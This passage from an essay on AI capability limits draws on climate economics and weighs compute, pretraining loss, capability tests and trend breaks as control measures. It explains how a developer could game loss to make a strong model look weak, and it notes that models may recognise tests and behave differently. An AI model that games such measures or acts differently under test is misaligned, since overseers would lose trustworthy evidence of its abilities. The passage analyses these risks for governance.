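Suppose *K* is $1 billion, *M* is $2 billion, and *r* and *δ* are both 5%. If the yearly chance of catastrophe rises by 1 percentage point for each unit of pollution above the limit, the catastrophe has to cost at least $2 billion a year to justify the limit. If the chance rises by only 0.1 percentage points, the catastrophe has to cost at least $11 billion a year. If *λ* is zero, so that the risk starts rising as gradually as in the 6.4 example, no loss is large enough to justify the limit, and accepting at least a little risk is always best.

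A regulator needs only minimum values for the size of the catastrophe and the risk to use this result. Margolis and Nævdal point out the paradox that showing a limit is the best policy takes less information than finding the best policy when a limit isn't. This is an advantage for AI, where people can often agree on the minimum size of a harm but not on its actual size.

They also suggest that a regulator who doesn't know where risk begins can apply the same reasoning at the lowest plausible level. The reasoning is weaker there, because the risk has probably not begun just above that level, so the average risk rises very slowly and *λ* is close to zero. By their own formula, going slightly further would then be better. Stopping at the safe end of an uncertain range is therefore seldom exactly right, but it may be nearly right, as it was when the developer gave up 0.2.

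Laws can also create thresholds beyond which the consequences suddenly get worse. Under the US Clean Air Act, local authorities risk losing control of economic development policy if pollution passes a federal limit. Margolis and Nævdal observe that stopping at the limit may then be the best choice for the authorities, even if the federal government should have regulated some other way. The same would be true of an AI company that faced a heavy enough fine for passing a limit.

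### Finding the edge by approaching it

A developer that advances one unit at a time can learn as it goes. Suppose it has reached 7 and nothing has happened. The danger point must then be between 7 and 10, so the chance of crossing it with the next unit has risen from 25% to 33%. At 9, the next unit is certain to cross it. Even if there was originally a 50% chance that no danger point existed, the risk of the next unit would rise from 12.5% at 6 to 20% at 9. A run of safe releases is evidence that the danger may not exist, but the next release can still be riskier than the last.

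Learning helps most when the loss is small and the developer notices immediately that it has crossed. With a loss of 2, the developer should advance to 9 and stop there if it has not yet crossed, because going on to 10 would gain 1 and certainly lose 2. If it has already crossed, it has nothing more to lose and should go on to 10. This plan averages 8.25, compared with 8 for going straight to 10. With a loss of 20, even immediate warning doesn't help, and the developer should still stop at 6.

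In *Watch Your Step* (2014), Lemoine and Traeger build learning of this kind into a model of the climate and the economy. In each period, policymakers observe how the climate has responded and revise their beliefs about where the threshold lies. Allowing for tipping points lowers the optimal peak warming by up to 0.5°C. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), also reports that tipping points raise the optimal near-term carbon tax by up to 45%. The tax rises further if policymakers dislike relying on probabilities they don't trust, although they note that this dislike could in principle lower the tax instead.

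The half-degree change came from improving the calculation, and it is large in a debate about 1.5°C and 2°C. Tipping points are therefore a reason to distrust a calculation that leaves them out, but their existence alone is not a reason to abandon calculation.

Whether caution is worthwhile also depends on whether holding back makes disaster less likely. Polasky and colleagues model a fishery that may suddenly change for the worse. In one version the fish die out, and in another they survive but reproduce more slowly. The chance of the change is either fixed or rises as people catch more fish.

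| What happens to the fish | Chance is the same whatever people do | Chance rises as people catch more |
|---|---|---|
| They die out | Catch more now | Could go either way |
| They reproduce more slowly | No change before the event | Catch less now |

With 5% interest and the simple growth curve that Polasky and colleagues use as an illustration, the best size for the fish stock is 47.5% of its natural maximum. If there is also a 5% chance each year that the fish will die out however many are left, the best level falls to 45%, because fish left in the sea are worth less if they may all be dead next year.

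An AI developer that expects its rivals to cause a disaster whatever it does is in much the same position, and a calculation would favour taking the profits now. If one company's restraint lowers the risk, the calculation favours more caution. The model is also simpler than the AI case in an important way, because it assumes the manager knows how the chance of disaster depends on the stock.

### When the expected loss has no finite value

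Expected harm can have no finite value if the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. Suppose there is a 1% chance of 100 units of harm, a 0.1% chance of 10,000, a 0.01% chance of 1 million, and so on without end. The first three possibilities add 1, 10 and 100 to the expected harm, for a total of 111. Including the fourth raises the total to 1,111, so the result depends mainly on where the analyst stops counting.

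The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought that climate change might be like this. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) starts from an ordinary statistical problem. Analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary using a limited number of observations, few or none of them disasters, so they can't rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a fat-tailed distribution, in which probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. In the standard formula, the value of extra consumption also rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

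Under Weitzman's "dismal theorem", if nothing limits the possible loss, people should give up an infinite amount today to secure one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. This holds however many observations the analysts have collected.

To show that this might matter in practice, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, and allowed for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated about a 5% chance of eventually warming by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, but called these figures extremely crude.

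An analyst can avoid the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. Weitzman sets this minimum using studies of how much people pay to reduce their risk of dying. It is about 1% of today's consumption if avoiding death is worth 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if the survival of civilisation is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person. The answer is then finite, but it may depend heavily on a minimum that nobody knows how to set.

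William Nordhaus, a Yale economist (not the Nordhaus who criticised planetary boundaries), agrees in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the choice of distribution is important, but concludes that the theorem applies only under limited conditions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) explains why. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance that it will hit. People don't behave like this, and it is hard to believe that they should.

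Fat tails alone also don't make the result infinite. In a simplified version of the theorem, it is infinite only if people's aversion to risk is greater than 1 plus *k*, which measures how quickly deeper collapses become rarer. If *k* is 3, collapses that leave people with half as much are eight times rarer. Nordhaus used falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate *k* at about 4.2, or 2.4 for the very worst cases. Aversion to risk would then have to exceed about 5.2 or 3.4, but Weitzman's own calculations use 2.

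This evidence is only mildly reassuring. A country whose economy collapses can still import food and receive aid from other countries, but a global catastrophe would leave no country able to help. The most extreme observations also all come from one country, Liberia. Nordhaus adds that ice-core records imply an upper bound of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. But Weitzman had already answered that a bound on warming doesn't put a bound on the damage, since nobody knows what 12°C would do.

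The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks the two economists disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities should count in decisions. This seems right, and it explains why more data did not settle the argument. In reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) defended the basic ideas more firmly than the technical details.

Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies. A policy should be judged by how much difference it makes, so if no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice, however terrible they are. For the same reason, the theorem can't support any particular limit. If the expected loss is infinite at both 350 and 400 parts per million of carbon dioxide, the theorem gives no reason to prefer 350. For AI, the theorem is a good argument against relying on a calculated total when nobody can put an upper bound on the harm, but choosing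 a limit still requires evidence about where the danger begins.

### A cap or a charge

People often cite Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) in favour of fixed limits. The paper compares two ways for a regulator to control a producer when the regulator doesn't know the producer's costs exactly. The regulator can order a quantity, such as a certain amount of pollution control, or set a price and let the producer decide how much to do. For AI, a price might be a tax on a model's expected harm or an insurance premium that rises with it.

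Suppose a regulator expects that removing the first tonne of a factory's pollution will cost $1, the second $2 and so on. Removing the tenth tonne is worth $10 to the public. The regulator can order the factory to remove 10 tonnes, or charge it $10 for every tonne it emits. If every tonne turns out to cost $2 more or $2 less than expected, the factory still removes 10 tonnes under the order. Under the charge, it removes 8 if costs are high and 12 if they are low.

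| Value of removing one more tonne | Best amount if costs are high | Best amount if costs are low | Loss under the order | Loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $10 | 8 tonnes | 12 tonnes | $2 | $0 |
| $3 less for each further tonne | 9.5 tonnes | 10.5 tonnes | $0.50 | $4.50 |

When the value is constant, the charge makes the factory respond to its costs in exactly the right way. When the value changes steeply, the best amount is close to 10 whatever the costs are, and the charge moves the factory too far from it. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the charge is

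Δ = *σ*²(*C* − *B*) / 2*C*²

where *σ*² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, *C* is how fast the cost of each further tonne rises, and *B* is how fast its value falls. In the example *σ*² is 4 and *C* is 1, so Δ is 2 when *B* is 0 and −4 when *B* is 3. A quantity limit is better whenever *B* is greater than *C*, meaning that the damage steepens faster than the cost of avoiding it.

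The formula assumes that errors about cost are small and unrelated to errors about the benefit, and that the regulator cannot change its order or charge for some time. If it could adjust either one continually, the two would work equally well. Having many independent producers favours the charge, because those that can cut pollution cheaply then cut more. But Weitzman judged that charges can go disastrously wrong more often than orders can. If each extra unit costs about the same as the last, a small mistake in the price leads producers to make far too much or far too little. In Weitzman's example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of aircraft, and nobody would rely on offering a price for flights to get that number.

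Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue that the case for quantity limits depends on the charge being fixed. If the charge per tonne rose with the damage, the factory in the steep case would choose 9.5 or 10.5 tonnes by itself. But the regulator would have to know how the damage rises, which is the hard part for dangerous AI. A charge also deters less when the harm is more than a company could pay.

For greenhouse gases, charges look better than caps. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, calculate that a charge produces several times the expected net benefits of a cap. The harm comes from gas built up over many decades, so one year's emissions barely change the damage that each further tonne does. A tipping point at a known level would make a cap better. When the tipping point could be anywhere from 6 to 10, the expected damage of a further unit jumps from 0 to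 5 at 6 and then stays there, so a cap is most useful near the start of that range.

In Weitzman's comparison, the regulator calculates both the order and the charge from the same estimates. His result is therefore about which form a rule should take, and it doesn't support choosing a limit without estimating harm, although people sometimes use it that way.

### Temperature targets and the social cost of carbon

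Climate economists have argued publicly about whether to start from a limit or from an estimate of harm. The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In theory, a government that charges this amount balances the costs and benefits of cutting emissions and accepts whatever warming follows. The alternative is to choose a target and then find the carbon price that would meet it.

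Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*, take the second approach. A government chooses a date for reaching net-zero emissions, when people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. The path to that date, in their words, "imperfectly balances" benefits and costs. Analysts then estimate the carbon price needed over the next few years, alongside other policies such as rules and subsidies. For net zero in the United States by 2050, they calculated a price of $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030.

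Kaufman avoids the social cost of carbon on the grounds that the risks are "far too complex for credible comprehensive damage estimates", as quoted in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *New model pricing carbon will help meet net zero climate change goals*. Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues, in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal*, also take the international climate targets as given and derive a price from them. They consider the US government's January 2021 interim estimates unreliable and too low to move policy towards those targets.

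The second complaint is weaker than the first. Falling short of a target doesn't make an estimate of harm wrong unless there is a separate reason to trust the target. There may be one, such as a tipping point that the estimate left out, but then that omission is what makes the estimate wrong.

Deriving the price from a target doesn't remove the uncertainty either. The highest price for 2025 is almost twice the lowest, and the results depend most on oil prices and the government's other climate policies. If the government subsidises electric cars, the price needed to meet the target falls, although each tonne of carbon does as much harm as before. The price therefore measures how hard the target is to reach, and deciding whether 2050 is a better date than 2040 or 2060 still requires an estimate of the damage.

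Both approaches are useful, but for different tasks. Estimates of harm, however rough, are the only way to compare one target with another. Once a government has a target, a price derived from it is more useful for planning the next five years than a damage estimate that reaches centuries ahead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose a similar division of tasks for AI thresholds.

### Conditions that favour each method

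| Question | A fixed limit does better if | A calculation does better if |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the loss? | It clearly exceeds the benefit per unit times the width of the danger zone, or nobody can put a ceiling on it | It has a known ceiling and is similar in size to the benefits |
| How does the risk begin? | Abruptly, at a level that people can roughly locate | Gradually, or with no particular starting level |
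| How wrong could the analysts be? | Nobody can check their estimates, or they gain from a high limit | They have a good record on similar questions |
| Does restraint lower the risk? | Yes | Very little, because others will cause the harm anyway |
| When do people notice that they have crossed? | Too late to go back | Early enough to reverse or contain the damage |

These conditions will often conflict. The size of the loss should usually decide, because it determines how much the others matter. Heron's developer could apply this rule with only a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose it believes that danger begins somewhere between 60 and 85 solved tasks, with every level equally likely, and that each further task Heron can solve is worth $4 million. Each task past 60 then adds a 1-in-25 chance of crossing the danger point, so the company should stop at 60 if crossing it would cost more than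 $100 million. The decision would be the same whether the attack would cost $200 million or $10 billion.

Then an analyst claims that the danger starts at 70 or higher. If crossing would cost $200 million, the company should keep the limit at 60 only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the analyst is wrong and the original range is right. If crossing would cost $10 billion, a 1% chance is enough.

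## How to choose what the limit is measured in

The calculation that put Heron's limit at 60 tasks assumed that solved tasks are the right thing to count. The company could instead limit the computation it uses in training, the model's skill at predicting text, or the speed at which its models improve. The choice of control variable matters because a company can stay within a limit on the wrong quantity while the danger grows.

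A good control variable rises and falls with the danger. People can measure it early enough to act before the danger arrives. It means the same thing for every developer, and a developer can't easily change the reading without changing the danger.

Carbon dioxide concentration does well on all four counts. Physics explains why each doubling traps roughly the same amount of extra heat, so scientists can estimate the warming in advance, within a range. Any laboratory with the right instrument gets the same reading, and nobody can lower it except by keeping carbon out of the air or taking it back out. The damage from a given amount of warming is much less certain, but no measure of AI capability has a theory behind it as good as the physics of the greenhouse effect.

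### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act uses training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also classify models below this threshold as systemic risks.

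Compute is the only one of these measures that a developer knows before training starts. An operation is also much the same unit at every company, and a very large training run is hard to hide because it needs so many chips.

The link between compute and danger weakens every year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a result that took 10²⁵ operations with the methods and data of 2019 would take about 2.3 × 10²³ with those of 2025, or about a 44th as many. To keep allowing the same level of ability, a compute limit would have had to fall by almost half every year.

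Patel and Han's experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a millionth of the EU figure, so the factor of 44 may not hold for frontier models. A limit on training compute also leaves out the computation people use to run a model afterwards, which can considerably raise its score on a hacking test.

These faults matter less for the EU's purpose than they would for a ban. If a harmless model falls above the line, the result is some unnecessary testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and as training gets more efficient, the Commission will have to rely more on its power to add models by name.

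### How to calculate pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems and gets a reward when it does well. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model, after the first stage, predicts text that the developer kept out of the training data.

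*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how loss is calculated. You give the model "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". You do this for every token in the test text, then average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. If a model gave four tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%, the negative logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss would be their average, 1.15. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0.

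Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, which is why people also call the loss log-perplexity. In the example, perplexity is about 3.2, so the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks predicting the next word is central to hacking and biology, though it may seem to have little to do with either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training a good predictor on a very large amount of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

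### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

Pachocki's article, which OpenAI published on 22 November 2026, gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a sample of the company's code. The losses and abilities in the table come from a German summary, KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

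| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Large gains in cybersecurity and maths |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open problems in maths |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

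Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing maths problems appeared one after another in a thread on the company's internal chat. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. AI research could see a similar burst of progress as early as 2027, and Pachocki doubts that methods for monitoring AI will keep up.

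The article therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning that a model writes as it works. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the article and hopes that AI companies will agree on common limits.

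Pachocki gives no figure for the first limit. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 has much weaker support than the zone of uncertainty around a planetary boundary, which it resembles. Geological records show what happened to ice sheets at different concentrations of carbon dioxide, whereas Pachocki extrapolates the range from recent progress. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

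*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains an earlier attempt to use theory to predict a model's ability from its loss. The lower the loss, the more text a judge has to read to tell the model from a human writer. From this, Liu calculates that a model able to write human-like scientific papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics. These results don't disprove the theory, because the calculation was about imitating human papers using pretraining alone, but anyone who had used it to set a limit would have set it far too high.

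Nobody knows the lowest possible loss either, as Pachocki concedes. It can't be zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Without knowing this floor, we can't tell whether a drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 is a large advance or a modest one. It removes more than half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.65, but only 13% if the floor is 0.30.

### Doubts about the curve

The proposal is urgent if loss keeps falling at its recent pace. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

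Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss produced the shape of the curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) considers this unlikely but possible, since OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and may not have corrected for this. The change came too early to explain a bend in 2026, but it could distort the earlier part of the curve.

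Ord also objects that OpenAI measured loss on code, which its recent models train on more heavily, so their loss could fall much faster on code than on other text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested this on 19 open-weight models. Models that predicted code well usually predicted web pages and other text well too, and the paper's main result hardly changed with the kind of text. This weakens Ord's objection, but the results could still differ for OpenAI's models and its private code.

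A third possibility is that the loss did fall that fast but won't continue to. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that used two years of accumulated research. If the company was catching up, the loss should soon fall more slowly. This seems the most natural reading of the bend, and it makes five months look more like a lower bound than a forecast.

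### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the proposal and publishes Anthropic's loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss to set a limit.

A limit measured in loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares OpenAI's models on a capability index where higher scores are better. The figures are from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

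| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Most of the benchmarks in this version are Anthropic's own, and the reference page *Epoch AI* warns that the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders therefore can't check Kaplan's numbers exactly, and a difference of three points may mean little. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is 22 points. Pachocki also concedes the main point, that step-by-step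 reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.

These cases show that loss is a poor way to rank finished models, but it could still limit how good a model can eventually become. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as letting the model use it. If that is right, GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 with the same reinforcement learning, and a cap on loss would slow progress without stopping it.

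Ivanov's study suggests that with a cap on loss, models would improve at about 52% of their current speed, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026 improved by 6.9 points a year on the public Epoch index if their loss stayed the same, while the best open-weight models, whose loss was also falling, improved by 13.3 points a year. Over two years, a cap would therefore reduce the gain from about 27 points to 14. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the real slowdown would be smaller.

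Loss can also change without a matching change in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 when two capability indices did not. METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. The opposite happened from 2023 to late 2025, when OpenAI's models improved greatly while their loss hardly changed, so loss has a bad record as a control variable.

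### How to make a strong model look weak

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could game the measure. A company would want a high measured loss to stay within the limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's view that changing the training method could raise the loss at almost no cost, without making the model weaker.

Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it can have any level of capability. A much smaller trick would also make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose a company trains a model to give one rare symbol a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the symbol makes up 1 in 300 tokens of the test text. The negative natural logarithm of 10⁻³⁰ is 69, so this symbol alone adds 0.23 to the average loss. A model with a loss of 0.76 would then score 0.99, the same as GPT-3.5.

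An auditor could catch this trick by checking which tokens account for the loss, but might miss subtler tricks. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) thinks pretraining loss is still harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company sabotages it.

Loss can mislead even when it is measured honestly, because it heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Suppose two models each answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gets nine right with 99% confidence but gives the correct answer to the tenth a probability of only 0.01%, so its loss is 0.93. The second gets eight right with 70% confidence and gives the correct answer a probability of 40% on the other two, so its loss is 0.47. The second model looks better although it answers fewer questions correctly. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that a more confident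 model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that companies forbidden to lower their loss will look for gains in reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings that reward success. Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty environments helped cause some recent incidents. This objection is the most serious because a shift to reinforcement learning could make models more dangerous at the same loss, while gaming would only make the limit useless.

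*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. They would then apply all of them at once when the limit rose. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, makes the same complaint about any limit on what models can do, and would rather cap compute. A cap on a company's total compute would slow its research too, because experiments need compute. A cap on the size of single training runs would not slow research, and it is closer to what the EU measures.

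### Comparing one company with another

Two companies' losses per token are not directly comparable, because the companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its tokens are easier to predict. Suppose two models are equally good, and for each one the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigns to a passage's tokens add up to 100. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. The second model appears to have passed a limit of 0.70, although it is no better than the first.

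Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would easily fix this problem. Several OpenAI employees told critics that such an adjustment would not be hard. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly about fairness, since OpenAI left its competitors to explain why OpenAI's measure would put them at a disadvantage.

The choice of test text causes more trouble. OpenAI tests on its own code, which other companies don't have and which probably resembles its models' training data. A shared text would help, but a company whose training data happened to resemble it would still get a lower loss for the same ability. Patel and Han decided against using loss in their experiments because their models had trained on different data. Kaplan says people can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves. So for now a company's loss is useful mainly for comparing its new models with its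 old ones, and only if its training data has not changed much.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of what a model can do are more directly related to harm than its loss is. The Frontier Model Forum describes a test of whether a model makes novices more successful in a simulated biological attack. If it does, that is much stronger evidence of danger than a fall in loss from 0.80 to 0.76. Testers also examine the finished model, so they don't miss the gains from reinforcement learning.

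Developers specify the worrying abilities in advance and build a test for each one, so they test only for dangers that somebody has already thought of. Pachocki's warning that nobody may be testing for the next important ability is a good reason to also track a general measure, which doesn't depend on a list.

Tests also become less useful as models improve and nearly all get full marks. The company can still apply an existing limit, because if Heron's successors all solve 100 tasks out of 100, they are plainly over the limit of 60. But it can no longer tell how far over they are, or use the test to set a second limit for models that need stricter safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track for the role that companies and governments expected them to play.

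A score also depends on what counts as success. KIberblick mentions a benchmark, SWE-CoWork, on which the best coding agents passed almost two-thirds of the individual checks but fully solved only 8 of 101 tasks. These agents would have exceeded a 60% limit if the score were the share of checks passed, but would have scored only about 8% if it were the share of tasks fully solved. Companies therefore have to fix the scoring method along with the limit.

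Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make low scores harder to trust. Testers also can't get a score until the developer has trained at least an early version of the model.

### A break in the trend

Companies worry that AI will take over AI research, so that each generation of models speeds up work on the next. No test or estimate of harm seems adequate for this danger. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm for cyberattacks, but don't try to do so for automated research. Automated research makes other dangers worse, such as a loss of control over AI or a concentration of power. It has no particular victims or method of attack, so there is no obvious list of pathways whose harms could be added up.

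Anterola and colleagues propose a limit on the rate of progress instead. Companies would choose a measure of progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether each new model breaks that trend. They say such a threshold covers the wording all three major companies already use. It also lets people take the danger seriously without putting a number on it.

Suppose a company releases a new model every four months, and its models have gained 10 points a year on some index, or about 3.3 points per release. If the next model scores 7 points higher, the pace of progress seems to have roughly doubled. But if the measured gain could be wrong by 4 points either way, the true gain could be anything from 3 to 11, and the company would need another release or two to be sure. By then, the faster progress would have continued for most of a year.

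The cause of a break can also be unclear. The running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with research. But nobody explained OpenAI's that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have started using large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

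Faster progress leaves less time to prepare safeguards whatever causes it, so the cause may not matter much for safety. If the rule is meant to detect automated research in particular, the cause does matter, and more direct evidence would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

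The result also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of four measures, which comes from a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. OpenAI's pretraining loss would have set off a trend alarm in early 2026, while the capability indices in METR's note would not have. If companies could choose the measure after seeing the results, they could pick one that had stayed on trend.

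The baseline also has to stay fixed. If a company recalculates its normal trend after every release, each acceleration soon becomes part of that trend, much as a baseline that includes competitors' models hides growing risk. Capability can also reach a dangerous level at a steady pace, so the rule needs a limit on capability alongside it.

### More than one measure

Climate scientists faced a similar problem, because a limit on carbon dioxide alone would allow any amount of methane and other gases that warm the planet. One use of the second climate boundary, on radiative forcing, is to close this gap by counting the effects together. A limit on pretraining loss has the same gap, because it would allow any amount of reinforcement learning, which also makes models more capable.

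Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also mentions "other measurements" but not how to combine them, which makes a large difference. Suppose the limits were a loss of 0.89 and an index score of 145:

| Model | Below 0.89 on loss | Above 145 on the index | Stop if either is true | Stop only if both are true |
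|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | No | No | Allow | Allow |
| o3 | No | Yes | Stop | Allow |
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | No | Stop | Allow |

A rule that stops a model only when it crosses both limits would stop none of the three, and a company could evade it by gaming either measure. Stopping a model that crosses either limit is safer, but each added measure causes more false alarms.

Companies can reduce that problem by using each measure for a different decision. A developer can use compute to decide which training runs need scrutiny before they begin. Loss is useful during pretraining, since Kaplan says it can forecast how strong the pretrained model will be. If Heron's developer saw an unexpectedly low loss, it could schedule its hacking tests earlier and look for abilities that no existing test covers. It would still base the release decision on the tests, unless the loss had fallen into a range that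 no earlier model had reached. In that case, the company would have no list of dangers to test for, and Pachocki's proposal to wait for better monitoring makes the most sense.

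## How to set the margin

A company has to act before its models reach the dangerous level, even if it has chosen a good measure and knows exactly where on it danger begins. Developers test a model only every few weeks or months, and it can improve in between. Testers may fail to draw out everything it can do, and scores vary by chance. Some models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Safeguards also take time to install, and the company will usually keep improving its models in the meantime.

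This margin is in addition to any caution about where the danger begins. If specialists think the danger begins between 150 and 170 on a capability index, the safe-end rule of the planetary boundaries gives a limit of 150, and the allowance for delays and errors is then subtracted from 150. Nuclear engineers also use "margin" in both senses. An OECD report on reactor safety describes one margin between the regulator's limit and the point of failure, and another between the plant's actual performance and the limit.

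### A budget for delays and errors

Suppose Heron's developer puts the danger level at 150 on such an index, and its best model gains 15 points a year. The developer tests every three months, so a model could pass the action level the day after a test and gain 3.75 points before the next one. Installing safeguards takes two months, which adds 2.5 points. The developer has also found that skilled outsiders sometimes get 5 more points out of a model than its own testers do.

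The last part of the margin is an allowance of 3.3 points for sampling error. If repeated tests of the same model have a standard deviation of 2 points, only about one test in 20 will fall more than 3.3 points (1.65 × 2) below the model's usual score. The parts add up to about 14.5 points, so the company should act when a model scores about 135.5.

| What the margin has to cover | Progress of 15 points a year | 30 points a year | 30 points a year, monthly tests, safeguards ready |
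|---|---|---|---|
| Progress between tests | 3.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Progress while installing safeguards | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Ability that testers miss | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sampling error | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Total | About 14.5 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Score at which to act | About 135.5 | About 129 | About 139 |

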